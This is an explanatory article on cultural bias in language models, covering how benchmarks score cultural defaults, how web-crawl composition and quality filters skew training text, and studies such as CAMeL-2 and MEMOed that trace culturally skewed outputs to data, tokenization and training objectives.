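# Cultural bias in language models and how benchmarks can reveal it

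## What a cultural default is and how a benchmark score is made

Language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. People all over the world ask them questions, and the right answer often depends on where the person lives. Many models answer such questions as if everyone lived in one of a few countries, and researchers treat this as a form of cultural bias.

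The answer to "When does the school year begin?" depends on the place. In Japan it typically begins in April, according to *Education System in Japan* (Embassy of Japan in the United States, 2025). In the Australian state of New South Wales, most students start on 3 February 2027, according to *2027 term dates* (NSW Department of Education). The United States has no single date. Pew Research Center's *'Back to school' means anytime from late July to after Labor Day* gives start dates for 1,551 school districts in 2023. More than two-thirds of students in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee went back in the week of 7 August, while about three-quarters of those in New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania went back after 4 September.

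Suppose someone types the question into a chatbot without mentioning a country, and the reply is "late August or early September". That is a fair answer for much of the United States but wrong for Tokyo or Sydney. A *cultural default* is the country or culture that a model bases its answer on when the question does not name one. The *locale* is the place whose laws, customs or facts determine the right answer, usually a country paired with a language, such as Spanish in Peru.

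It takes many questions to tell which country a model leans towards, because one reply can fit several defaults. French and English schools, for example, also go back around September. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions, including a version of the school question. A model can also decline to guess. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o pairs of cities or first names and asked which was more likely "here". Without any cultural context, it refused to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions.

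### From raw text to an assistant

Developers build a model in stages. The first and largest is *pretraining*, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) a little better. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) formally states the goal as maximising the conditional probability of each token given the tokens before it, or P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

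That formula doesn't account for whether a statement is true or where the reader lives. If most sentences in the training text that start with "The school year begins in" continue with "September", and a few continue with "April", a model that has learned the text well will give "September" the higher probability.

A model that has only been pretrained is a *base model*. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. It may therefore respond to the school question with another question, as though continuing a list. *Post-training* is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with *instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is still trained to predict the next token, but on requests paired with good answers. The model is then trained on preferences. People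 rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers use its predictions as a reward for the first model. Some methods skip the second model and adjust the assistant directly from the rankings.

A default can enter at any of these points. If the people who write or rank the example answers have American schools in mind, their choices also make the model more likely to say September, whatever the pretraining text contained.

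### From answers to a single number

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Many benchmarks use multiple choice because a program can mark it. Testers commonly either ask the model to write the letter of the right option, or read off the probability the model gives to each option and count the most probable one as its answer.

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, a test of over 220,000 questions in 91 languages, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) score the answer letter a model writes rather than the probability it assigns to each option. They chose letters because several commercial models do not reveal their probabilities, and because an option's length, or the way it splits into tokens, can distort those probabilities. They acknowledge that a model loses the mark if it gives the right answer in the wrong format.

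Either way, the right answer is among the options shown, and blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares the two kinds of task using questions about the Igbo, a people of southeastern Nigeria. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, picked the correct option on 87.0% of the multiple-choice items. When asked to answer in its own words, it gave a fully correct explanation 2.3% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the stricter standard for a full explanation, but the gap is still far too wide to use the multiple-choice score as a substitute for the explanation score.

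Most of the older and better-known benchmarks are in English, so developers often translate them to test other languages. This works for *culturally agnostic* questions, such as one about prime numbers, which need no knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The school question is *culturally sensitive*. If an American version is translated into Japanese, the answer key still has the American date, so a model that answers "April" to a Japanese reader is marked wrong. MMLU is a widely used English exam for models. Romanou and colleagues class the knowledge in three of its translated descendants as US-centric, although one of them is available in 42 languages.

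The last step is to compute the *aggregate score*, the average result over all questions. Each correct answer counts as 1 and each incorrect answer as 0, so the average is the fraction of correct answers, called accuracy. In a multilingual test, researchers may first average within each language and then across languages, so that languages with more questions don't have more weight in the score.

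An overall score can hide a cultural default. If 900 of a test's 1,000 questions have an answer that holds in the United States, a model that answers every question as if it were about the United States, and gets every American fact right, scores 90% overall but zero on the other 100 questions.

Real results are less extreme, but the average still hides variation. In INCLUDE-2.0, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best overall accuracy when each question came in its original language, at 79.7%. It scored 86.4% on widely documented facts about a region and 75.2% on facts recorded mainly in local sources. At least one other model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight, and the ranking of models within a language mostly followed the overall ranking. Overall accuracy was therefore reasonably useful for ranking the models, but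 a poor guide to how well any of them serves a particular place.

### Three causes of the same wrong answer

Suppose a model answers "September" to the school question in Japanese, but the answer key has April. Romanou and colleagues list three possible reasons for such a failure. The model may lack the fact, it may have the fact but assume a Western country, or it may handle Japanese badly and misread the question.

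All three occur. To find missing facts, Romanou and colleagues looked for questions on which a pool of 23 models did no better than chance, both in the original language and in English. These made up 13.6% of their questions about fixed regional facts and over 30% in a few countries. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. (A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, so the figures are best read as upper estimates.)

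A model can default to the wrong country, as Veselovsky and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, but when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, the model answered "orange". It answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan, so it had the correct information but didn't use it by default.

Weak language skill is clearest on culturally agnostic questions, where local knowledge cannot help. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) compared English with 13 other languages on such questions and found that the models did better in English than in all 13, including Chinese and French. A model can also know a lot about a country but do poorly in its language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that the older GPT-4 answered nearly 80% of questions about China and India correctly, averaged across all the test languages, while the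 models examined in the paper did poorly in Chinese and Hindi.

An accuracy figure records a zero in each case. To tell the causes apart, a researcher has to ask the same thing in more than one way. In the simplest case the results would come out like this:

| Cause of the error | Asked in Japanese, no country named | Asked in Japanese, Japan named | Asked in English, Japan named |
|---|---|---|---|
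| The model lacks the fact | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| The model assumes another country | wrong | right | right |
| The model handles Japanese poorly | wrong | wrong | right |

In actual models, causes combine, and some facts are easier to draw out in the local language than in English. Romanou and colleagues looked at regional questions that a leading commercial model got right in only one of the two languages, and found that it was the original language 61% to 73% of the time. A wrong answer in English therefore does not prove that the model lacks the fact. Romanou and colleagues also excluded questions like the school one, where each region has its own right answer, from their search for missing facts, because a model may fail those simply by picking the wrong jurisdiction.

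### Capability and propensity

The second cause differs in kind from the other two. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) summarizes this difference as one between a capability, which is what a system can do, and a propensity, which is what it tends to do.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capabilities and propensities mathematically. More of a capability never hurts, so the paper writes the chance of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a determines how sharply success depends on the difference between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Too much or too little of a propensity can reduce the chance of success, so the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling. The result is a hill-shaped curve, where success is likely only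 if the propensity is within a range that depends on the question.

Their example is a system that must choose the pot with more money but is biased toward red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, it chooses correctly even with a much stronger bias. The system's arithmetic is equally good in both cases.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They did not test countries, but a leaning towards America fits the same description, since it doesn't reduce accuracy on American questions but reduces it considerably on Japanese ones. For cultural questions, capability means what a model can answer when the question names the country, and propensity means what it answers when the question doesn't. "When does the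 school year begin in Japan?" tests capability, while "When does the school year begin?" tests propensity. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that existing cultural benchmarks mostly name the country, and such questions can't show which country a model assumes by default.

### What stands in for culture

Anthropologists treat culture as something people practise, argue over and change. Benchmark designers need labels they can count, so they use a stand-in for culture, such as region or language. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 375 papers on culture in language technology and found that dataset makers rely more on coarse stand-ins than on established social science frameworks. An earlier survey of 90 papers, *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), counted 37 that used region, 35 that used language and 17 that used both. Region and language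 are strongly correlated, especially when the regions are countries, but they do not always match.

A user's language is only a loose indicator of their country. Mor-Lan and colleagues note that French is an official language in 29 countries, and those countries do not share a school calendar or a tax year. For migrants, language does not indicate country at all. A Japanese-speaking family in Sydney that asks in Japanese when the school year starts needs the answer "February", but a test that infers country from language would mark that answer wrong.

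Country works better for anything a national government decides, but it misses variation within a country. In the school example, students in the far west of New South Wales start a week later than those in the rest of the state, and an American answer that ignores the district can be off by a month. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 cultural benchmarks and faulted six for treating nations as cultures, which hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. One of the six puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Another takes Arabic to mean "Middle Eastern culture", which leaves out Arabic speakers elsewhere. Many benchmarks also draw their material from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where rural and indigenous people have little presence.

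A third stand-in is the people who answered a survey. The World Values Survey, for example, asks people in many countries the same questions about values, and researchers compare a model's answers with those of each national sample. If they compare averages, a country split evenly between opposing views looks the same as one where everyone is undecided. Comparing the full distribution of answers fixes that, but a national sample still contains few members of a small minority.

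The stand-ins still have some value. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating them as showing only part of a culture, which seems right, but this limits what a result can mean. A study that finds an "American default" has usually found that a model defaults to American laws, dates and institutions. It may show little about whose manners or beliefs the model's answers reflect.

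### Two claims to test

The usual explanation for cultural defaults is that the training text is mostly about certain countries, so the model assumes those countries. This is plausible given how pretraining works, but post-training could also create or strengthen a default. If the pretraining text were the whole explanation, a base model should lean towards America about as strongly as the assistant that developers make from it.

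The other claim, which developers make, is that a high aggregate score is a sign of general competence. If so, a user in Accra can rely on the model as much as a user in Chicago can. The claim is doubtful if models with high scores do much worse on some countries' questions than on others', or if a model can keep its high score while giving every user an American answer.

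## What is in the training text, and which outputs can be traced to it

If cultural defaults come from the pretraining text, that text should lean towards the countries that models assume. This is hard to check because the companies behind the leading models do not publish what they train on. Much of it comes from the web, though, and a foundation called Common Crawl copies web pages and gives the copies away. The archive it released in October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. Developers have built many training sets from its archives, and Common Crawl's list of them includes C4, which Google made in 2019, and FineWeb, which Hugging Face made in 2024.

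### How much of the text is English

Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, ran a language detector on 100,000 of the longer documents in Common Crawl. English made up 43.0% of them. Russian came second with 9.8%, and Japanese and Chinese had about 4% each. Most other languages barely register. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* counts 122 languages that each had under 0.1% of the pages in an August 2026 crawl. (The 1.7 billion in the title is less reliable, since Keenable found speaker numbers for only seven of those languages.)

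Whether 43% is too much English depends on the comparison. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates that only about 20% of web pages are in English and 19% are in Chinese. If that estimate is right, English's share of the crawl is twice its share of the web, while Chinese's is about a fifth of its share. Common Crawl says that it has too much English, and in December 2024 it started a project with speakers of other languages to correct this. The work was still under way in mid-2026 (Skrenta, *Q2 2026 Update*, 2026).

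The text that models train on seems to be even more heavily English. Takase and Honda estimated the mix of languages without seeing any of that text, by looking at what the models generate. They gave each base model only the marker that opens a document, then sampled one token at a time from the probabilities the model learned in pretraining. The first few tokens determine the language, and over many samples each language should appear about as often as it did in training. They generated 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens from each model and ran the same language detector on them.

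| Source | English | Chinese | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, US) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 (Google, US) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, China) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | 63.4% | 0.1% | 36.4% | 0.0% |

Even the Chinese and Japanese developers appear to have trained mostly on English. To check the method, Takase and Honda used Llama 2, an older model whose language shares Meta published (89.7% English). They compared the published ranking of languages with their estimated one using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of Llama 2, and between 0.61 and 0.71 for three models with public training text. This is reasonably good evidence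 for the order of the languages but weaker evidence for the size of their shares, so the 92.3% for Llama 3.1 could be off by some points. The method also works less well after post-training. The correlation fell to about 0.6 for fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so the method is poorly suited to commercial models that the public can only use as finished assistants.

Takase and Honda also compared models on tests in Japanese. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computing used to train the models on Japanese text (R² = 0.57). Scores on mathematics and general exam questions translated into Japanese rose with the total computing used for training on text in any language (R² = 0.60). So knowledge of a culture seems to depend on text in its language, although these models came from several developers and differ in many other ways.

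The share of text in each language is only a rough guide to which countries the text is about, because an English page may come from Lagos and an Arabic page may describe Paris. Developers also discard much of the crawl before training, and what they keep can change the mix of places and people within a single language.

### How a quality filter works

A raw crawl contains a lot of repeated privacy notices, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech. No one can read billions of pages to remove these, so developers use a program to score the pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 model, which let them examine each step.

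The first step is to choose examples of good writing. For GPT-3 these were Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues took about 80 million words from a version of each and, for contrast, 240 million words from random Common Crawl pages.

Next, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. It gives each word or short run of words a weight, which is positive if the run is more typical of the reference texts and negative if more typical of the crawl. A page's score is P(high quality) = σ(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ), where xⱼ measures how often run j occurs on the page, wⱼ is its weight, b is a constant and σ is again the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On text not used in training, the classifier picked the right group 91.7% of the time.

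Finally, the developer uses the scores to choose which pages to keep. One option is a fixed threshold. RedPajama, an open training set, excludes pages that score below 0.25 on a similar classifier. OpenAI instead sampled pages according to their scores, which let some low-scoring pages through.

The score measures how closely a page resembles the reference texts, and no one checks whether the page is accurate or well written. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores of reliable and unreliable news outlets. The reference texts also lean heavily towards the United States and Britain. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* supply the most documents. Seven of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia are American presidents.

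### Whose pages the filters remove

To compare scores for the same kind of text by writers from different backgrounds, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census data. Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. The individual effects were small. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score was one point higher for each doubling of local home values, or for each rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. A school in an entirely rural county would score about seven points below one in an entirely urban county. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

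Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored about 25 points higher. If the same holds for the rest of the web, the filter would remove a lot of writing about everyday life, where much of what people call culture shows up. The study covers only writing by American teenagers, so it can't show how the filter treats writing from other countries.

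In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) looked beyond the United States. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl, each largely in English, with an "about" page on which the owners say who and where they are. They used software to extract the owners' occupations and countries, then ran ten common filters on one other page from each site. For most of the filters that give a score, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages.

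Geography had the largest effect on the filters meant to detect English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because East Asian sites more often sell industrial products, and lists of product names score badly whatever their region. But Asian pages still had the lowest English scores when Lucy and colleagues held the topic constant. Some contained local names that the detectors mistook for another language. Others were bilingual, with a Chinese translation beside the English text, for example. Detectors that assign one language to a whole page handle these badly.

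Topic again affected the quality classifiers' scores more than place did. The GPT-3-style filter put 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth and 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages. They tested each filter separately, but developers apply several in a row, so small losses at each stage could add up.

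Filters can also exclude a way of speaking. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open training sets for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Their classifier, which estimates from a text's wording how likely it is to be in this variety, flagged between 0.007% and 0.12% of documents in the full sets. It flagged 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered set of educational pages that they included for comparison.

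Even these tiny shares are probably too high. Three native speakers checked 1,054 of the texts from C4 and found features of the variety in fewer than half of those in every band of the classifier's scores. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. They judged that 51% of the texts with these features in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were posts by companies imitating the style.

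C4 excludes any page that contains a word from a block list of offensive words. A version without this filter also exists, so the filter's effect can be measured directly. According to counts by Deas and colleagues, the filter cut the total from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8%, and cut documents flagged as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, or 37%.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 newer filters on web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, their name for the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen scored the African American Language texts lower. Those texts were also about a third shorter on average, and being short alone can lower a text's score, so dialect may not account for the whole difference. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference text, which is unexpected if formal reference texts put African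 American Language at a disadvantage.

Many of the filters in these studies are several years old. For current commercial models nobody outside the companies can say which ones are in use, but open projects document theirs:

| Filter | Which pages pass | Documented uses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 classifier | those resembling Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | GPT-3 (2020) |
| Wikipedia-citation classifier | those resembling pages that Wikipedia cites | LLaMA and RedPajama (2023) |
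| Gopher rules | those with normal word lengths, little repetition and common English words | Gopher (2021), Chinchilla (2022), RefinedWeb (2023) |
| CLD2 | those it labels as English | The Pile (2020); Common Crawl's own language statistics (2026) |
| Educational filter | those with teaching value | FineWeb-Edu (2024) |

CLD2 is therefore still in use, at least for counting languages. Older filters also still affect the data, since some later training sets include C4 unchanged. Newer filters keep whichever pages raise a model's benchmark scores, and Deas and colleagues point out that those benchmarks are unlikely to contain any African American Language.

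### From document counts to answers

The audits describe a model's training text. To connect that text with the model's outputs, researchers need to know how often a fact occurs in it and whether the model gets that fact right. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made this comparison early on, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, with models that are now obsolete. For a trivia question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and over 55% when around 10,000 did.

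To check whether rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues tested human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia page, and the humans did best on the rarest facts. They also trained one model on C4 and a second on C4 with every document relevant to a sample of questions removed, about 30% of the text. The second model did far worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text themselves.

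Extrapolating from 2022 models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need something like a quadrillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to do well on rare facts. That estimate is now of historical interest only. However, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their literature review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare and cultural knowledge.

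### Memorised dishes and generic ones

A model's free writing about a culture is harder to trace to its training text than its answer to a trivia question, which has one right answer. The writing may reflect something specific the model learned about that culture, or it may just use common words. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, devised a method called MEMOed to distinguish the two and applied it to OLMo-7B, a small model whose training text anyone can search.

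MEMOed has a model continue openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". It collects 300 continuations about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures, and extracts every dish and garment. It then looks for training documents that could have taught the model to connect, say, miso soup with Japan.

A document counts if it mentions both the dish and Japan and is mainly about Japan. Li and colleagues measure how much a document is about Japan by dividing its mentions of Japan by its mentions of all other cultures and taking the base-2 logarithm. A document with six mentions of Japan and three of other countries scores log₂(6/3) = 1, and one with three mentions of Japan and four of other countries scores about −0.4. Documents that score zero or above count if the dish and the country appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most that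 the model can process at once. Documents that score between −1 and 0 count only if the two appear within two sentences of each other.

Li and colleagues then divide the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mention the dish. They calculate this fraction for every culture for which the model produced the dish. If Japan's fraction is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they classify miso soup as memorised for Japan. They call a dish or garment *diffuse* if the model produced it for at least half of the 110 cultures. Chicken, rice and jeans are examples.

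Memorised items made up 46% of the distinct dishes and 26% of the distinct garments, but the model produced most of them rarely. Diffuse items were in 79% of its answers about food and 91% of those about clothing, while memorised items averaged 4% and under 1%. The memorised share varied widely by culture; for food, it was about 42% for Mexico and zero for Trinidad. Cultures that appear in more training documents had more memorised items, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised items.

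The model also moved items from one culture to another. It put South Koreans in kimonos, for instance, and items more often came from cultures with a lot of training text than from those with little. Here the method has a weakness. It classes biryani as memorised for India and therefore as borrowed when the model serves it to a Pakistani neighbour, although Pakistanis eat plenty of biryani. The cutoff causes trouble too. Among n values, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average, so a dish that the model produced for only six or seven cultures can never reach 2.6. (Li and colleagues use a different rule for five or fewer.)

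These flaws affect the borderline cases more than the main result, which is that a model can have learned a culture's dishes and still answer "chicken". That answer is vague but not American. A model may give vague answers when its training text contains little about a culture, and a study that counts only missing local details would not distinguish them from American answers.

### Arabic text about the West

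Tests in Arabic can help separate a text's language from its subject. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAMeL, a test made from 628 Arabic sentences, each with a gap, and 20,368 names of people, dishes, places and other things associated with Arab or Western culture. Some of the sentences make sense only with an Arab name in the gap. Models trained only on Arabic still often gave Western names a higher probability than Arab ones.

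To find the source of Western preferences in Arabic language models, Naous and colleagues examined six Arabic training sets. On each, they trained a simple model that predicts the next word from counts of four-word sequences, so its preferences directly reflect the text. Arabic Wikipedia produced the most Western preferences, followed by international news and then the web crawl. Local news and Twitter produced the fewest. Naous and colleagues attribute the Wikipedia result to its many articles on Western subjects, and they suggest that the web crawl contains a lot of text machine-translated from English. Twitter may have had an advantage because the test sentences came from there. The Wikipedia result is a problem for anyone building a quality filter, since these filters usually treat Wikipedia as the model of good text.

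The follow-up, CAMeL-2, complicates the explanation. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) expanded the collection to 58,086 names and added 117 longer passages, for a total of 367 contexts. They provided all the names and contexts in both Arabic and English, so they can give a model the same passage about the same town in either language.

Their first measure is the Cultural Bias Score, which Naous and colleagues had introduced with CAMeL. For an Arab name a, it is

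CBS(a) = (1 / (K × M)) Σₖ Σⱼ 1[P(bⱼ | cₖ) > P(a | cₖ)]

Here c₁ to c_K are sentences that call for an Arab name, b₁ to b_M are Western names of the same type, and P is the probability that the model gives a name in the gap. The term 1[…] is 1 if the Western name has the higher probability and 0 otherwise. The score is thus the share of contests that the Western names win. Take the Arab dish makloube, two sentences and three Western dishes, with invented probabilities:

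| Sentence | Makloube | Lasagna | Pancakes | Meatloaf | Western wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Today's lunch is Arab, I've cooked …" | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1 of 3 |
| "My grandmother's Arab recipe for …" | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 2 of 3 |

The model gives the Western dish a higher probability in three of the six comparisons, so the score is 50%. It should be close to zero, because no Western dish fits either sentence. But a model that gave Arab and Western dishes equal probability, without using the sentence, would also score about 50%. The original CAMeL study reported averages of 40% to 60% for most models, and about the same on neutral sentences where any name would fit. This is better evidence that the models did not use the cultural clues than that they strongly favoured Western answers.

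In CAMeL-2, scores were lower in English than in Arabic for nearly every type of name, falling as low as 15% to 30% for people and places. Names of food and drink were difficult in both languages.

Naous and Xu also set two tasks in which the name is already in the text. In question answering, the model has to copy the name from a passage. In entity recognition, it has to mark which words are names. The F1 score for this task combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its marks that are correct. The table shows how much better two models did on Western names than on Arab ones, in percentage points for question answering and F1 points for entity recognition. A negative number means the model did better on Arab names.

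| Type of name | Llama 3.3 70B, question answering: Arabic | English | XLM-R, entity recognition: Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 14.9 | 1.3 | 27.3 | 6.2 |
| Women's names | 14.0 | −0.7 | 20.4 | −1.5 |
| Sports clubs | 10.4 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Food | 0.6 | 2.4 | 9.8 | −1.1 |
| Authors | −2.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.7 |

XLM-R is much older and smaller, and its gaps are mostly wider. In both models, the large gaps appear in Arabic and nearly vanish in English. If the models were short of text about Arab places, we would expect larger gaps in English, because Arabic text presumably mentions those places more often.

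### When more mentions make things worse

Naous and Xu then counted how often each Arab name occurs in mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages. The models did poorly on some names with fewer than ten mentions, as Kandpal and colleagues would have predicted, and best on names with roughly 1,000 to 100,000. Above a million mentions, accuracy dropped again, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

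Many of the very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube* also means "flipped", and one place name is also the word for "proposed". Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent place names in each Arab country and looked them up in a dictionary. Most of the largest models were right nearly 90% of the time on names with no other meaning, but barely reached 70% on names that are also ordinary words. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% in countries where many place names have a second meaning. It did best on the Comoros, an Arab League member whose place names come from Comorian and mean nothing else in Arabic. Western names usually have no second meaning in Arabic either, because writers spell out the foreign sound, and the model recognised about 90% of Western places.

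Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish add to the confusion because they also use the Arabic script, so the same string of letters can have different meanings in the training text of a model trained on all of them. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane, for example, is also a Persian word for "weight". Accuracy fell as Arab names became more common in text in these languages. The drop was smaller for personal names, probably because the other languages also use them as personal names.

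The third factor is tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens. The usual methods give each frequent word its own token and split rare words into several. A place name that is also a common word therefore gets the same single token as that word, and the model can tell the two apart only from the surrounding text. Accuracy was lowest on these names and higher on names split into several tokens. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which have more single-token words, did worse on single-token names than models with medium-sized vocabularies.

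The amount of Arabic text in the training data does not by itself explain why models do badly on Arab culture. If it did, accuracy would keep rising with the number of mentions, and it doesn't. Adding ordinary Arabic text adds pages where *makloube* means "flipped" as well as pages where it names the dish, and a vocabulary fitted to that text is more likely to give both meanings the same token. More text specifically about the dish might still help, because mentions are counted by matching letter strings, which can't separate the two meanings. Larger models also did better on both kinds of name.

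The finding also changes what the gap means, because the benchmark can record a language error as a Western advantage. If a model overlooks a town because its name looks like the Arabic word for "proposed", the error comes from difficulty with Arabic, not from an assumption that the user lives in Europe.

Other languages show different patterns from Arabic, as we would expect if the cause lies partly in features of Arabic. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine Asian languages, with 19,530 names and 2,173 contexts. In sentences that called for a local name, four open models still gave the Western name the higher probability in 30% to 40% of comparisons in most cases. But when the task was to copy a name out of a passage, the models were usually more accurate on Asian names. Qwen 2.5 was 19 points more accurate on Japanese names than on Western ones in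 Japanese, but 14 points more accurate on Western names in Vietnamese. In English, most gaps were between one and five points.

Camellia also found that models whose vocabularies covered more of a language's script tended to do better at choosing local names, whereas in the Arabic study a very large vocabulary went with lower accuracy. Both results could be true, because the tasks differ and a bigger vocabulary is often a sign of more training text in the language. The Arabic study alone is therefore not enough reason to cut a model's vocabulary.

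### Working without the real training data

Li and colleagues could search the text their model was trained on. The makers of Llama, Qwen and most other strong models keep their training text private, so Naous and Xu counted names in mC4 instead. This substitution is reasonable up to a point. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that facts common in one were common in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. But all five were in English, and nobody has shown that Arabic collections agree as closely.

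Language detection is a particular worry because an automatic detector sorted mC4's pages by language, and any Persian page it mistook for Arabic would add Persian words to the Arabic counts. Detectors make enough errors on web text that Common Crawl and its partners released a new test for them in 109 languages, described in *CommonLID* (2026). A private training set has also gone through its own filters, which may have removed many of the pages in mC4.

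The links between text and output described here are all correlations, except in the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues. A language with few web pages usually also has fewer people writing example answers during post-training and fewer developers checking the results, and either could produce the same pattern. The retraining experiment dealt with trivia. It showed that deleting documents about Dante makes a model worse at questions about Dante, but it did not show that deleting documents about American schools would stop a model from answering "September".

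## How training objectives and changes to the data affect cultural defaults

Even if American schools dominated a training set, pretraining alone would not make a model answer every time that school starts in September, because it trains the model to match the proportions in its text. The most common answer can become nearly certain later, when software picks an answer from the model's probabilities or when developers train the model on preferences. Researchers have also changed the training data to see how the answers change.

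### From a majority to a single answer

Let q be the question, a an answer and ℓ the locale that a piece of text is about. Then

P(a | q) = Σ_ℓ P(ℓ | q) × P(a | q, ℓ)

In any body of text, the frequency of answer a to question q is an average of P(a | q, ℓ) over locales, weighted by P(ℓ | q). Here P(ℓ | q) is the share of locale ℓ in the text where the question comes up, and P(a | q, ℓ) is how often answer a follows in text about that locale. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. With enough text and enough parameters, a model therefore ends up close to the weighted average, even though nobody labelled the pages by country. For the model, P(ℓ | q) is then the propensity, or default, and P(a | q, ℓ) is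 the capability.

In an invented example, the United States has a share of 0.60, Australia 0.25 and Japan 0.15, and each country has one answer (September, February and April, respectively). The model learns to give the answers probabilities equal to these shares, which results in an average penalty of 0.94, using natural logarithms. A model that gave September 0.98 and the other two months 0.01 each would have a penalty of 1.85, so pretraining discourages exaggerating the majority. If the preceding text made the country clear, the penalty could fall to zero, so pretraining also rewards a model for using any clue to location.

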